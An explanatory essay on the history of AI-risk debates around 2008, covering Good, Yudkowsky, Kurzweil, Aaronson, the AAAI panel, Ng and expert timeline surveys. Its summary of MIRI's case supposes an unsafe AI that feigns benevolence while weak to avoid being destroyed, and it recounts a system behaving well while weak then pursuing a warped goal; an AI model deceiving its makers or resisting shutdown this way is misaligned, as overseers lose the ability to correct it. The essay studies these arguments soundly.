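# Why early concern about AI risk was dismissed as premature, and how progress in machine learning changed that assessment

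## The warning, and what AI could do in 2008

AI risk, in its strongest form, is the possibility that machines more capable than people will escape human control and do irreversible harm, up to human extinction. Around 2008, only a handful of writers treated this as a practical problem that needed research immediately. Most AI researchers who considered the warning thought it was premature. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out this view in a 2008 essay, and a panel of the field's main American society largely shared it. Since then, engineers have built systems that converse, write software and prove theorems, mostly with a method that few people rated highly in 2008. Many people who had thought the danger was remote have changed their minds.

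Much of the dispute was about the arrival of human-level AI, meaning a system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a typical person. Many researchers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though their definitions differ. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, and a careful one gives a probability for each date. Someone in 2008 might have put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2025, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, with the remaining 20% for later or never. That person's median forecast is 2050, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. A forecast with a distant median can still include a real chance of early arrival, in this case 10% within 17 years. For a group, the median forecast is the middle one of its members' dates.

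### The intelligence explosion

The core of the warning comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, including Good's claim that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

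In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early, so he was not trying to stop anyone from building one. He also thought one would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century, which was wrong. That mistake does little to weaken his argument, which is about what would happen after such a machine existed and contains no date.

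Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, made the proviso his main subject. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) appeared in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) began with how easily people come to believe they understand AI. They picture a mind and give it human motives without noticing. But human minds are a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

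Nobody can therefore infer a machine's goals from its intelligence. Yudkowsky mocked the assumption that an AI will do something because it can as the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", after the example of concluding that the future will be full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them. Pessimists make this mistake when they argue that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity because it could, and optimists make it when they argue the same about curing diseases. He argued that engineers need to know how to build a powerful system with a particular, beneficial goal, and he named that field of study "Friendly AI". He warned that researchers could cause a catastrophe without malice, by assembling working parts without deep understanding and wrongly believing that the result would be friendly.

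He also thought the change might come very fast, and compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from the atom as "moonshine". In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started a self-sustaining reaction in a pile of graphite and uranium. Whether such a reaction grows or dies out depends on the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. For an AI that improves itself, let *k* be the number of further improvements of the same size that each improvement leads to. One improvement then yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in all, so a small difference in the AI can make a very large difference in the outcome. If *k* is 0.9994, the total comes to about 1,670 and the process dies out, but if *k* is 1.0006, the total keeps growing until something else stops it.

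But the comparison gives no value for *k*. Yudkowsky conceded this years later to the science journalist John Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He said that the explosion fizzles if *k* is below one, and that only facts about algorithms can settle whether it is. The economist Robin Hanson had pressed him on self-improving AI in late 2008, in an online debate that the two later published as a book.

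People often told Yudkowsky that nobody needed to worry about Friendly AI because nobody yet had AI. He replied that past technological revolutions had seldom come with clear warning, and that the necessary mathematics would take years and had to be ready before AI was built. He thought faster computers made matters worse because they made AI easier to build without helping to make it friendly. Natural selection had produced human intelligence through enormous trial and error, with no understanding, so he argued that builders with more computing power would need less understanding.

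Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), summarized the case in a few pages. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that the danger came from an AI's indifference to people, and dismissed robot hatred as science fiction. They wrote that an AI might have other uses for the scarce resources people need. An unsafe system might also pretend to be benevolent while it was weak, because its makers would otherwise destroy it.

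Under the heading "Is Concern Premature?", Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that nobody knew how to build human-level AI, so nobody could be confident it would arrive within a few decades. But they argued that nobody could rule it out either. Researchers now had advantages their predecessors lacked, including better learning algorithms, faster hardware and enormous datasets. Because so much was at stake, the institute wanted safety plans to allow for AI arriving in the medium term. In the web version, MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the staff declined outright to forecast a date.

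### Kurzweil's forecast

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, gave dates for his predictions. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge conversing with it could not tell it from a person. He expected the "Singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability, to follow in about 2045. He recalled that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later, and he attributed the computer's win to the continual doubling of computer power.

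AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's arithmetic. By the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. This would add 10²⁶ computations per second of new capacity every year, which was Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶, and each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of humanity. AI Impacts found no reason in Kurzweil's book why a billionfold excess should mark the turning point. For the software, Kurzweil also had to assume that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially and would be complete enough in time.

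He discussed dangers but was hopeful, expecting people to merge with their machines, overcome disease and live much longer. The Los Angeles Times reviewer wrote in *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045* that he sounded "like a religious evangelist".

Critics often took Yudkowsky for a follower of Kurzweil. Horgan admitted that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had made this assumption. But Yudkowsky and Kurzweil disagreed on most of the relevant points. Yudkowsky held that AI was a software problem, that nobody could use Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to predict when it would arrive, and that good outcomes would take hard work. In a 2007 post for MIRI, he complained that people kept mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". Kurzweil's smooth curves and Good's explosion even conflict in their strong forms, because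 once machines smarter than people do the research, progress should leave the old curve, and nobody can use that curve to predict 2099. An objection to Kurzweil's dates therefore does not weaken Good's argument.

### What worked and what did not

In July 2006 researchers gathered at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire to mark fifty years since the summer project that launched their field. The project's organisers had proposed that ten men working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as language, abstraction and machine self-improvement. One of them, John McCarthy, said in *It's a no-brainer* (Bradbury, 2006), an article for *The Independent*, that he had hoped for substantial progress towards human-level AI. The project did not achieve this, mainly because "AI was a lot harder to develop than was anticipated".

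The successes were real but narrow. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in May 1997. Brock Brower, who sat on the anniversary conference's steering committee, called it an "idiot savant" that could do nothing but play chess. Car navigation devices planned routes across whole countries. In both tasks, a programmer can write down every legal move or every road for the computer to search.

Driving is harder, because the computer must first work out where the road is. In October 2005 a car from Stanford University covered about 130 miles of desert roads without a driver and won $2 million from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told Bradbury that the car could only guess where the road was, and that its software weighed the guesses by probability. Driving on city streets, with other traffic and road-blocks, was still to come.

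AI could not yet handle general vision, speech or conversation. Dictation software could transcribe speech, but no program could discuss what the speaker had said. Some digital cameras could steady the image in the viewfinder but not identify what was in it. Rollo Carpenter's program Joan won him £1,000 in the 2006 Loebner Prize as the most humanlike conversational program, but the £50,000 prize for the first program to pass the Turing test remained unclaimed. Machine translation had made more progress. Peter Norvig of Google told the Dartmouth audience that statistical methods could now translate between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy, though nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic.

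Speakers at Dartmouth were proud of particular results but cautious about the field as a whole. They disagreed about whether AI should rest on logic or probability, and whether it should imitate human psychology. They had no general theory of intelligence or learning. Kurzweil predicted a machine that could pass the Turing test within 25 years, but many disagreed. In a poll there, most respondents put full machine intelligence more than fifty years away or ruled it out. A machine-learning researcher later told MIT Technology Review that AI had by then been a disappointment for so many years that "artificial stupidity" seemed the better name.

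Yudkowsky thought this history also explained why so few researchers discussed safety. The field had embarrassed itself with large promises, and it had developed a taboo against talking about human-level ability and a stronger one against making claims without a running program to support them. He was speculating from private conversations, and his explanation is hard to test, but it fits what McCarthy and others said about their own past.

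### Learning from examples

Neural networks, the method behind most later progress, were already decades old. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers start with arbitrary values, feed in an example, compare the output with the right answer, and calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. They then shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat.

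A network with a single parameter *w* shows the procedure. Suppose it multiplies its input by *w*, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. With *w* at 1, the output is 2. Engineers call the measure of error the loss, and a common choice is the squared error, here (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so increasing *w* will reduce the loss. Subtracting a tenth of the slope from *w* gives 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. Another step brings *w* to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3, the correct value. Training a practical network applies the same procedure to thousands to billions of parameters arranged in layers, with the aim of producing good answers on examples that were not used in training.

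The examples are the training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In a simple design, each example takes about six operations per parameter. One pass through a million examples with a million-parameter network therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² FLOP. Increasing both the parameters and the data tenfold increases the compute a hundredfold.

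In 2008 few researchers expected this method to lead anywhere near human-level AI. Networks with many layers were hard to train, large collections of labelled examples were rare, and rival statistical methods often did as well with less trouble. Marvin Minsky, another organiser of the 1956 project, told the Dartmouth conference that he had dropped his early work on neural nets because other approaches looked more promising. Researchers who hoped to copy the brain were far short of its scale. Steven Furber of Manchester University was building a network of one million artificial neurons. A human brain has some 100 billion, and he told Bradbury that nobody knew how to connect that many. Dissenters included Simon Osindero, who worked with Geoffrey Hinton and presented more powerful networks at the Dartmouth conference.

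Good had dissented forty years earlier, believing that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Yudkowsky sided with the doubters and compared early hopes for neural networks to alchemy. His deeper objection was that nobody could see how a trained network reached its decisions. He retold a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about researchers who trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network sorted 100 new pictures perfectly but did no better than chance in the US Army's own tests. All the tank pictures came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

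Yudkowsky feared the same failure in a machine's goals. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and gestures, and that builders then base the machines' values on this learned response. Yudkowsky objected that such a system might behave well while it was weak and later fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard answered that the tank story did not apply to reinforcement learning (learning from reward) in general, and that he had since replaced the proposal. Yudkowsky wanted designs whose goals would provably stay fixed while the machine rewrote itself. He said the nightmare would be a set of powerful, publicly available techniques that could produce AI but could not make it friendly unless researchers redid three decades of work.

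## What critics meant by too early

Critics who called the warning premature rarely set out their reasoning step by step, and they did not all rely on the same reasons. Collected and numbered, the reasons form the "too early" argument:

1. Human-level AI is far off.
2. Nobody can know when it will arrive.
3. Researchers lack basic insights that they would need in order to build it.
4. The people who know the field best are not worried.
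5. Nobody can do anything useful about the danger yet.

The conclusion is that AI risk does not merit attention now, where "now" means about 2008.

A critic can hold some of these claims and reject others. The claim that AI is far off conflicts with the claim that nobody can know its date, because someone who has no idea when AI will arrive cannot be confident that it will take centuries. Weaker versions of the two are compatible, because a forecaster can give a distant median date and still be very uncertain. But anyone who makes such a forecast needs a reason to ignore the chance that AI will arrive early.

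The need for new insights could support either the claim that AI's arrival date is unknown or the claim that AI is far off. If researchers need one great idea, somebody might have it next year or in two hundred years, but if they need hundreds of ideas, each building on the last, the work will probably take a long time.

Expert opinion works differently because it is secondhand evidence. Researchers who are calm about AI presumably have reasons, such as believing that advanced AI is far off or that it requires insights no one has had yet. An outsider who cannot judge those reasons may defer to the researchers, as the philanthropic analyst Holden Karnofsky at first did. But the researchers' calm and their reasons for it do not count as two separate reasons to think concern is premature.

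Whether safety researchers can do useful work now depends only partly on when AI will arrive. If AI were ten years away but would rest on a design that nobody had yet thought of, they might have nothing to study until the design appeared. But if AI were a century away and learning to control it would take even longer, the work should start at once. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raises this second possibility against people who dismiss the risk as distant.

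All five premises are also compatible with the danger being real. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorted objections to AI risk into six categories. He classed "Superintelligence is Impossible" as a technical objection, and "Too Far" and "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI" as objections about priorities. He put "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" in another category and "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" under "biased objections". He did not list the unknown date as an objection. Yampolskiy is a partisan who compares denial of AI risk to denial of climate change, but his distinctions are useful even to someone who rejects the label "biased".

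### Aaronson's five reasons

Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, was mainly answering Kurzweil, whose book he had just read. He shared Kurzweil's values: he wanted an end to disease and death, and he thought that machines which asked for rights with originality, humour and wit should get them. But where Kurzweil saw steady progress, Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" against a background of malice, stupidity and greed. He gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about the Singularity. In the comments, he extended the essay to AI risk when he replied to Yudkowsky and others, who had raised the danger of uncontrolled AI.

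Aaronson's first reason, which he called the most important, was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions that they would have to answer first. He drew a comparison with P versus NP, a problem in his own field, which is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Theorists can state it exactly and know what would count as an answer, but they have no idea how to find one, so they work on easier questions first. Aaronson thought about building human-level AI the same way, and he had learned to hedge when people asked how long it would take. Mathematicians did eventually prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the greatest of their predecessors could not have said how far away the proof was. He told one commenter that AI is "a problem so hard that we don't even know how hard it is". That supports the claims that insight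 was missing and the date was unknown, but it does not show that AI is far off.

Second, the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong goal. Aaronson could not say what might be wrong with copying a mind into a computer, but he gave little weight to the fact that nobody had yet found a fatal objection. He asked whether anyone before 1950 had written a forecast of the twenty-first century that does not seem quaint today. A reader suggested an 1889 novel by a former prime minister of New Zealand, in which air travel is universal and women hold many of the highest offices.

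The third reason was comparative advantage. He thought that, given how little anyone knew, there was not much worth saying about the Singularity, and that other people were already saying it well. He was content for a few people to devote their lives to the subject, as a few should perhaps devote theirs to asteroid collisions, because their work reduced the need for everyone else to study it. His conclusion was therefore milder than the one in the numbered argument, and he even recommended Yudkowsky's chapter on AI risk to his readers.

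Aaronson's fourth point was the Doomsday Argument, which assumes that a person is equally likely to occupy any place in the order of all human births. The chance of being in the first tenth is then 10%. So one can be 90% confident that future births will number less than nine times those so far, which rules out billions of years of growing population. Aaronson knew the rebuttals and took from the argument only "a certain check on futurian optimism". That check counts against Kurzweil's paradise but doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. One commenter, Michael Vassar, argued that the Doomsday Argument should make people take dangerous technologies more seriously, since these could cause the early end it implies.

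The last reason was his own limited experience of AI. At twelve he had tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test and obey Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. He finished the user interface but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question. At Cornell University he programmed a team of football-playing robots, which taught him little about intelligence. He thought the field was making exciting progress but was still a long way from matching what a billion years of evolution had produced. In his view, a science could be healthy without being on course to reach its final goal in anyone's lifetime. Forced to guess "at gunpoint", he expected "a slog of many more centuries or millennia". Yudkowsky disputed this in the comments.

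The sentence ends by allowing for "black swans", rare events that nobody foresees. Aaronson had cut the phrase from his first draft because he thought it might confuse people, but he restored it after Vassar questioned the guess. He explained that the long slog depended on there being no such surprise, which was far from a safe assumption.

His best argument for a long wait came in his answer to Yudkowsky, who had written of AI's "key". Aaronson thought that AI, like cancer or climate change, had no single key but "a million little keys", each of which only gives access to further locks. Suppose that AI needs one insight, which takes a hundred years to find on average and is as likely to turn up in one year as in the next. The chance of finding it within ten years is about 10%. Now suppose that AI needs a hundred insights in sequence, each taking a year on average. The average wait is still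 a hundred years, but the chance of finishing within ten is practically nil, because nearly every step would have to go much faster than usual. A person can therefore be fairly confident about the total time without knowing how long each step will take, provided that no black swan discovery speeds up all the steps at once.

He called his prediction of a long wait a probabilistic guess and granted that somebody might find the key to AI next year. But he said he might equally be wrong about a message from extraterrestrials or a disease that ends civilization. Because so many events were conceivable and he had no idea how to assign probabilities to them, he saw little choice but to work on what seemed interesting or important and stay alert for new developments.

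Aaronson argued that if AI was many centuries away, nobody could know how to prepare for it, or whether the preparations would do more harm than good. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, objected that people would get only one chance to shape a powerful AI and could not repair a mistake afterwards. Aaronson said he understood this but questioned how much thinking about it so early would help.

In *Aaronson on Singularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson agreed that "hand coded AI seems damn hard and far off", but he rejected the inference that concern was therefore premature. He was more concerned with whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, which he thought likely within about half a century. He also thought that more study could substantially reduce everyone's ignorance, and that few good academics tried because most of them found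 the subject silly.

Aaronson told Vassar that he had said the Singularity was far off, not that it was "physically impossible". He also doubted that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Any computer above a certain threshold can simulate any other, though more slowly, so he expected a superintelligence to resemble a person thinking perhaps ten thousand times faster. Ordinary people could follow history only by replaying it in extreme slow motion. This offers limited comfort to anyone worried about control, since a mind that fast would do a year's thinking in under an hour.

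### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the American society mentioned earlier, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired the panel with Bart Selman, who had taught Aaronson at Cornell. AAAI lists twenty-five members, including Sebastian Thrun, whose laboratory had built the winning desert car, and Andrew Ng, who taught machine learning at Stanford. None of the writers who had warned about AI was a member, but AAAI asked the panel to respond to fears about the loss of human control, citing Good and Vinge.

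One group studied the pace of AI and the question of control, another nearer-term disruption, and a third ethics and law. After months of discussion by email and telephone, nineteen members met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. Several of them presented highlights in July at a large AI conference in Pasadena (IJCAI programme page, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*, 2009).

The co-chairs published an interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The group on pace and control suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". It wanted people to focus on shorter-term problems they could act on.

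Yet the panel's members agreed that it was worth doing more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different versions were and what risks each would bring. Many of the people the panel disagreed with would have welcomed research on verification, although Yudkowsky wanted guarantees about a machine's goals and the panel asked only for a better understanding of how systems behaved.

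The panel accepted that some dangers called for action before they appeared. Horvitz and Selman described how criminals or hostile governments might one day use AI to build malicious software that learned about its victims over long periods and then secretly acted against them. They knew of no such case, but the panel still favoured research on defences. Its members were evidently willing to prepare for a threat they could picture as an extension of existing software, but did not see an intelligence explosion that way.

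The strongest part of their case was a comparison with biology. Molecular biologists had also met at Asilomar, in 1975, to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different sources. Horvitz and Selman chose the site partly for its symbolism, but stressed the differences between the two situations. The biologists had only recently learned to alter genes, the field was moving fast, and there had recently been a moratorium on the research. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The panel thought the sense of urgency came largely from non-experts, a book by Kurzweil and a forthcoming film of the same name.

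In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled the general sentiment as a call for careful study with "no high urgency for immediate action". The panel's members had felt that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. Selman reported that many AI researchers had since changed their minds.

The interim report is better as a record of opinion than as an argument. It gives no date or probability for human-level AI, even though AAAI had asked the panel to consider the timing of possible successes. It gives almost no reasons for the panel's scepticism about losing control, apart from the pace of progress. It also treats Kurzweil's hopes and the fears in popular films as two forms of the same radical outlook, which makes it hard to tell how closely the members had examined Good's argument or Yudkowsky's.

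They may also have been less united than the phrase "overall comfort" suggests. Barbara Grosz, another member, later led the committee in charge of a long-running Stanford study that grew out of the panel. Her slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, list among the panel's findings that AI researchers differed about the potential for loss of control. They also list technical surprises that might cause a jump in capabilities, with deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) as an example. It is unclear whether the panel used that example in 2009 or Grosz added it with hindsight.

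The final report had still not appeared three years later, when Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* in a book about the Singularity, with two short responses. The machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel thought the panel's caution reflected disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, which might still come fairly soon. He warned that simply dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge was friendlier and agreed that better collaboration between people and machines was important. He expected more people to take up the subject over time, mostly for happy reasons.

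### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the most quotable version of the "too early" argument in early 2015, six years after he attended the Asilomar meeting. By then he had helped to create Google's deep-learning project, Google Brain, and had become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, people might have colonized Mars and be dying of its pollution, and someone might ask how he could fail to care about them. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

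Ng's joke about Mars combines several premises. He thought an evil AI might appear in hundreds or thousands of years, though he added that he did not know. He also said that, with the problem so distant, he had no idea how to work on it productively. A planner today does not know how a Martian colony will house its people or get its power, but the colonists will know both and have better tools. If the same is true of AI, early safety work is likely to be wasted even if the danger eventually proves real.

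Ng also had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far off. When the interviewer asked about sentient machines in forty years, he replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. He cited machine translation as evidence. Programs had processed nearly all the existing texts with matching English and Chinese versions, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of that material. He inferred that people must learn by a very different method. In September, *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015) reported a fuller version of his argument. Ng said that nearly all of AI's economic value came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples to match an input, such as an email, with an output, such as the label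 "spam". He called this a very narrow form of learning. People also learn by observing the world, and he said that researchers had not yet found the right ideas for making computers do so.

He also appealed to expertise, contrasting "those of us shipping AI technology" with outsiders such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Splinter pointed out that not every practitioner agreed. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, had made an ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

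Ng was more worried that machines might displace workers faster than industrialization had displaced farm labourers. When he repeated the Mars comparison at a conference in March 2016, he conceded that robots might one day be intelligent enough to be dangerous. He had already sat on a committee to study the matter, but according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), he did not want to sit on one, though he had no objection to other people forming them.

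The Mars comparison also assumes that no one is likely to attempt the thing critics are worried about. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes a reply that the analogy is convenient because it is extremely unlikely that anyone would try to move billions of people to Mars. Some researchers, however, had already said that they aimed to build human-level AI. A closer parallel would be a Mars programme that was recruiting settlers before anyone had worked out how they would breathe.

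### Nordmann's objection to the exponential story

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt Technical University, instead attacked the story of accelerating progress that led people to expect human-level AI soon. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), his essay in the June 2008 special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on the Singularity, gave no estimate of when human-level AI would arrive.

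Nordmann began by denying that technological change was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to information technology and the contraceptive pill. People had walked on the Moon, but "with little to come of it". Aaronson made a similar comparison in the comments on his own essay, and predicted less technological change in the twenty-first century than in the twentieth.

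Believers in acceleration could point to the steep rise in productivity after about 1750. Nordmann attributed this rise to capitalism, which creates new markets and divides labour ever more finely, and said that nobody should equate it with technological progress. Even a real acceleration would not justify assuming that it would continue. Moore's law had held so well partly because chip manufacturers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums on meeting it. Brain research and medicine had no such plan, and even the chip industry expected to reach physical limits.

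His best example was the brain–machine interface, a device that lets a person send signals to a computer by thought. In 2002 people could transmit 2 bits per minute, and by 2006 they could transmit 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. A twentyfold gain every four years would give about 1.4 million bits per minute by then, and Nordmann joked that the computer would presumably transmit thoughts before anyone had them. The projection does not account for the intense concentration a user needs to send each bit. Removing that need would require much better knowledge of how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain, which faster chips do not provide.

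Nordmann also thought that scientists working together were too easily carried away, whereas the AAAI panel cited the comfort of scientists as a reason for calm. In his view, large projects now combined so many disciplines that an engineer had to take a physiologist's claims on trust, and vice versa. People who would have been sceptical within their own field stopped checking, and "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". He wanted the public to debate the problems that technology was already causing, and he considered speculation about the far future an irresponsible distraction from them.

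This is a serious objection to Kurzweil's dates. If Nordmann was right, a smooth curve gave no reason to expect human-level AI by 2029 or 2045. But that would not be evidence that it was far off. In a comment under the essay, a reader called TomC similarly argued that past acceleration was only supporting evidence, and that the real question was whether anyone could muster enough processing power to create an AI that improved itself.

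## How far off human-level AI was thought to be, 2006 to 2013

Aaronson held to his guess of centuries or millennia in a 2009 video conversation with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky suggested that people would build an AI able to improve itself within one to ten decades, and Aaronson replied that "a few thousand years" seemed more reasonable. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, quoted the exchange in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) and pointed out that the two estimates imply very different policies. If most researchers had shared Aaronson's view, critics would have had good support for claiming that human-level AI was far off. Several people polled researchers on this between 2006 and 2013, and the answers depended heavily on whom they asked and how they worded the question.

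### The Dartmouth poll

The poll most favourable to the critics took place at AI@50, the 2006 Dartmouth anniversary conference. The organisers polled the audience but did not publish the results. The philosophers Vincent Müller, who had attended, and Nick Bostrom later published some of them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One question was how soon machines would be able to simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 (41%) chose "more than 50 years", another 50 chose "never", and the remaining 23 expected it within fifty years.

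The voters included prominent AI researchers, all the surviving participants of the 1956 project, a few theoreticians and graduate students whom DARPA had paid to attend. Muehlhauser discounted the poll partly because so many voters were students.

He also objected to the wording. Some people may have taken "every aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness, which many believe no machine could have. He suspected that far fewer would have answered "never" if the organisers had asked when AI would replace people in almost all jobs. Another result from the same day supports him. The organisers asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Only 15 of 110 voters said "never", and 51 expected it within fifty years. Thirteen fewer people answered this question, too few to explain the drop of 35 in "never" votes.

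The answer "more than 50 years" also covers a very wide range, from 2060 to Aaronson's few thousand years. John McCarthy told the conference that human-level AI was likely, but not assured, by 2056. Someone only slightly less hopeful would have given the same answer as the 41%.

### Polls that asked for probabilities

Later pollsters asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, described a poll of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who wanted to build AGI, held in Washington in March 2009, the month after the AAAI panel met at Asilomar. The median dates for an AI that could pass the Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*.

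Seventeen of the 21 respondents were doing AI research, but people who attend a conference on building AGI are likely to be unusually hopeful about it. They did not all have the same test in mind. Some asked what "Turing test" meant, and the pollsters told them to think of an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. Respondents also disagreed about which abilities would come first. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier for a machine than the Turing test, because passing the test would also require faking human irrationality. Another expected that better language processing might let a program pass a third-grade school exam "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child". Most doubted that even $100 billion a year would speed up progress much, and many thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few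 dedicated researchers.

In January 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute polled 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported a median of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. They warned that the sample was small and self-selected, and that the survey proved nothing in particular. In 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel emailed researchers and asked about an AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. By May 2013 he had full numerical answers from 19 experts, with a median of 2035. His definition leaves out much of what people do, so such an AI might arrive before full human-level AI.

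Müller and Bostrom ran the largest of these polls in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and "singularity", which they thought would put some people off, and coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person. Respondents were to assume that scientific work would continue without a major disruption. Müller and Bostrom invited four groups:

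- people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of large claims;
- people at two Oxford conferences on AGI in December 2012;
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence;
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

Of the 549 people asked, 170 (31%) replied. The response rate was 65% at the AGI conferences, 29% among the most cited authors and 10% in the Greek association. The table gives the median date for each probability.

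| Poll | Answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 (Turing test) | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–12 | 19 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom: philosophy and theory | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Müller and Bostrom: AGI conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom: Greek association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
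| Müller and Bostrom: most cited authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom: all four groups | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Participants in the AGI conferences gave 42% of the answers, which strongly influenced the often-quoted combined date of 2040. The medians for the other three groups, between 2048 and 2050, are only slightly later but better reflect what AI researchers in general expected.

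The averages also leave out everyone who ticked "never". For the 90% chance, 28 people did, and counting them would make the median later than 2075. Only seven did for the 50% chance, too few to move that median much. Some very late answers pulled the mean date for a 50% chance to 2081, four decades after the median.

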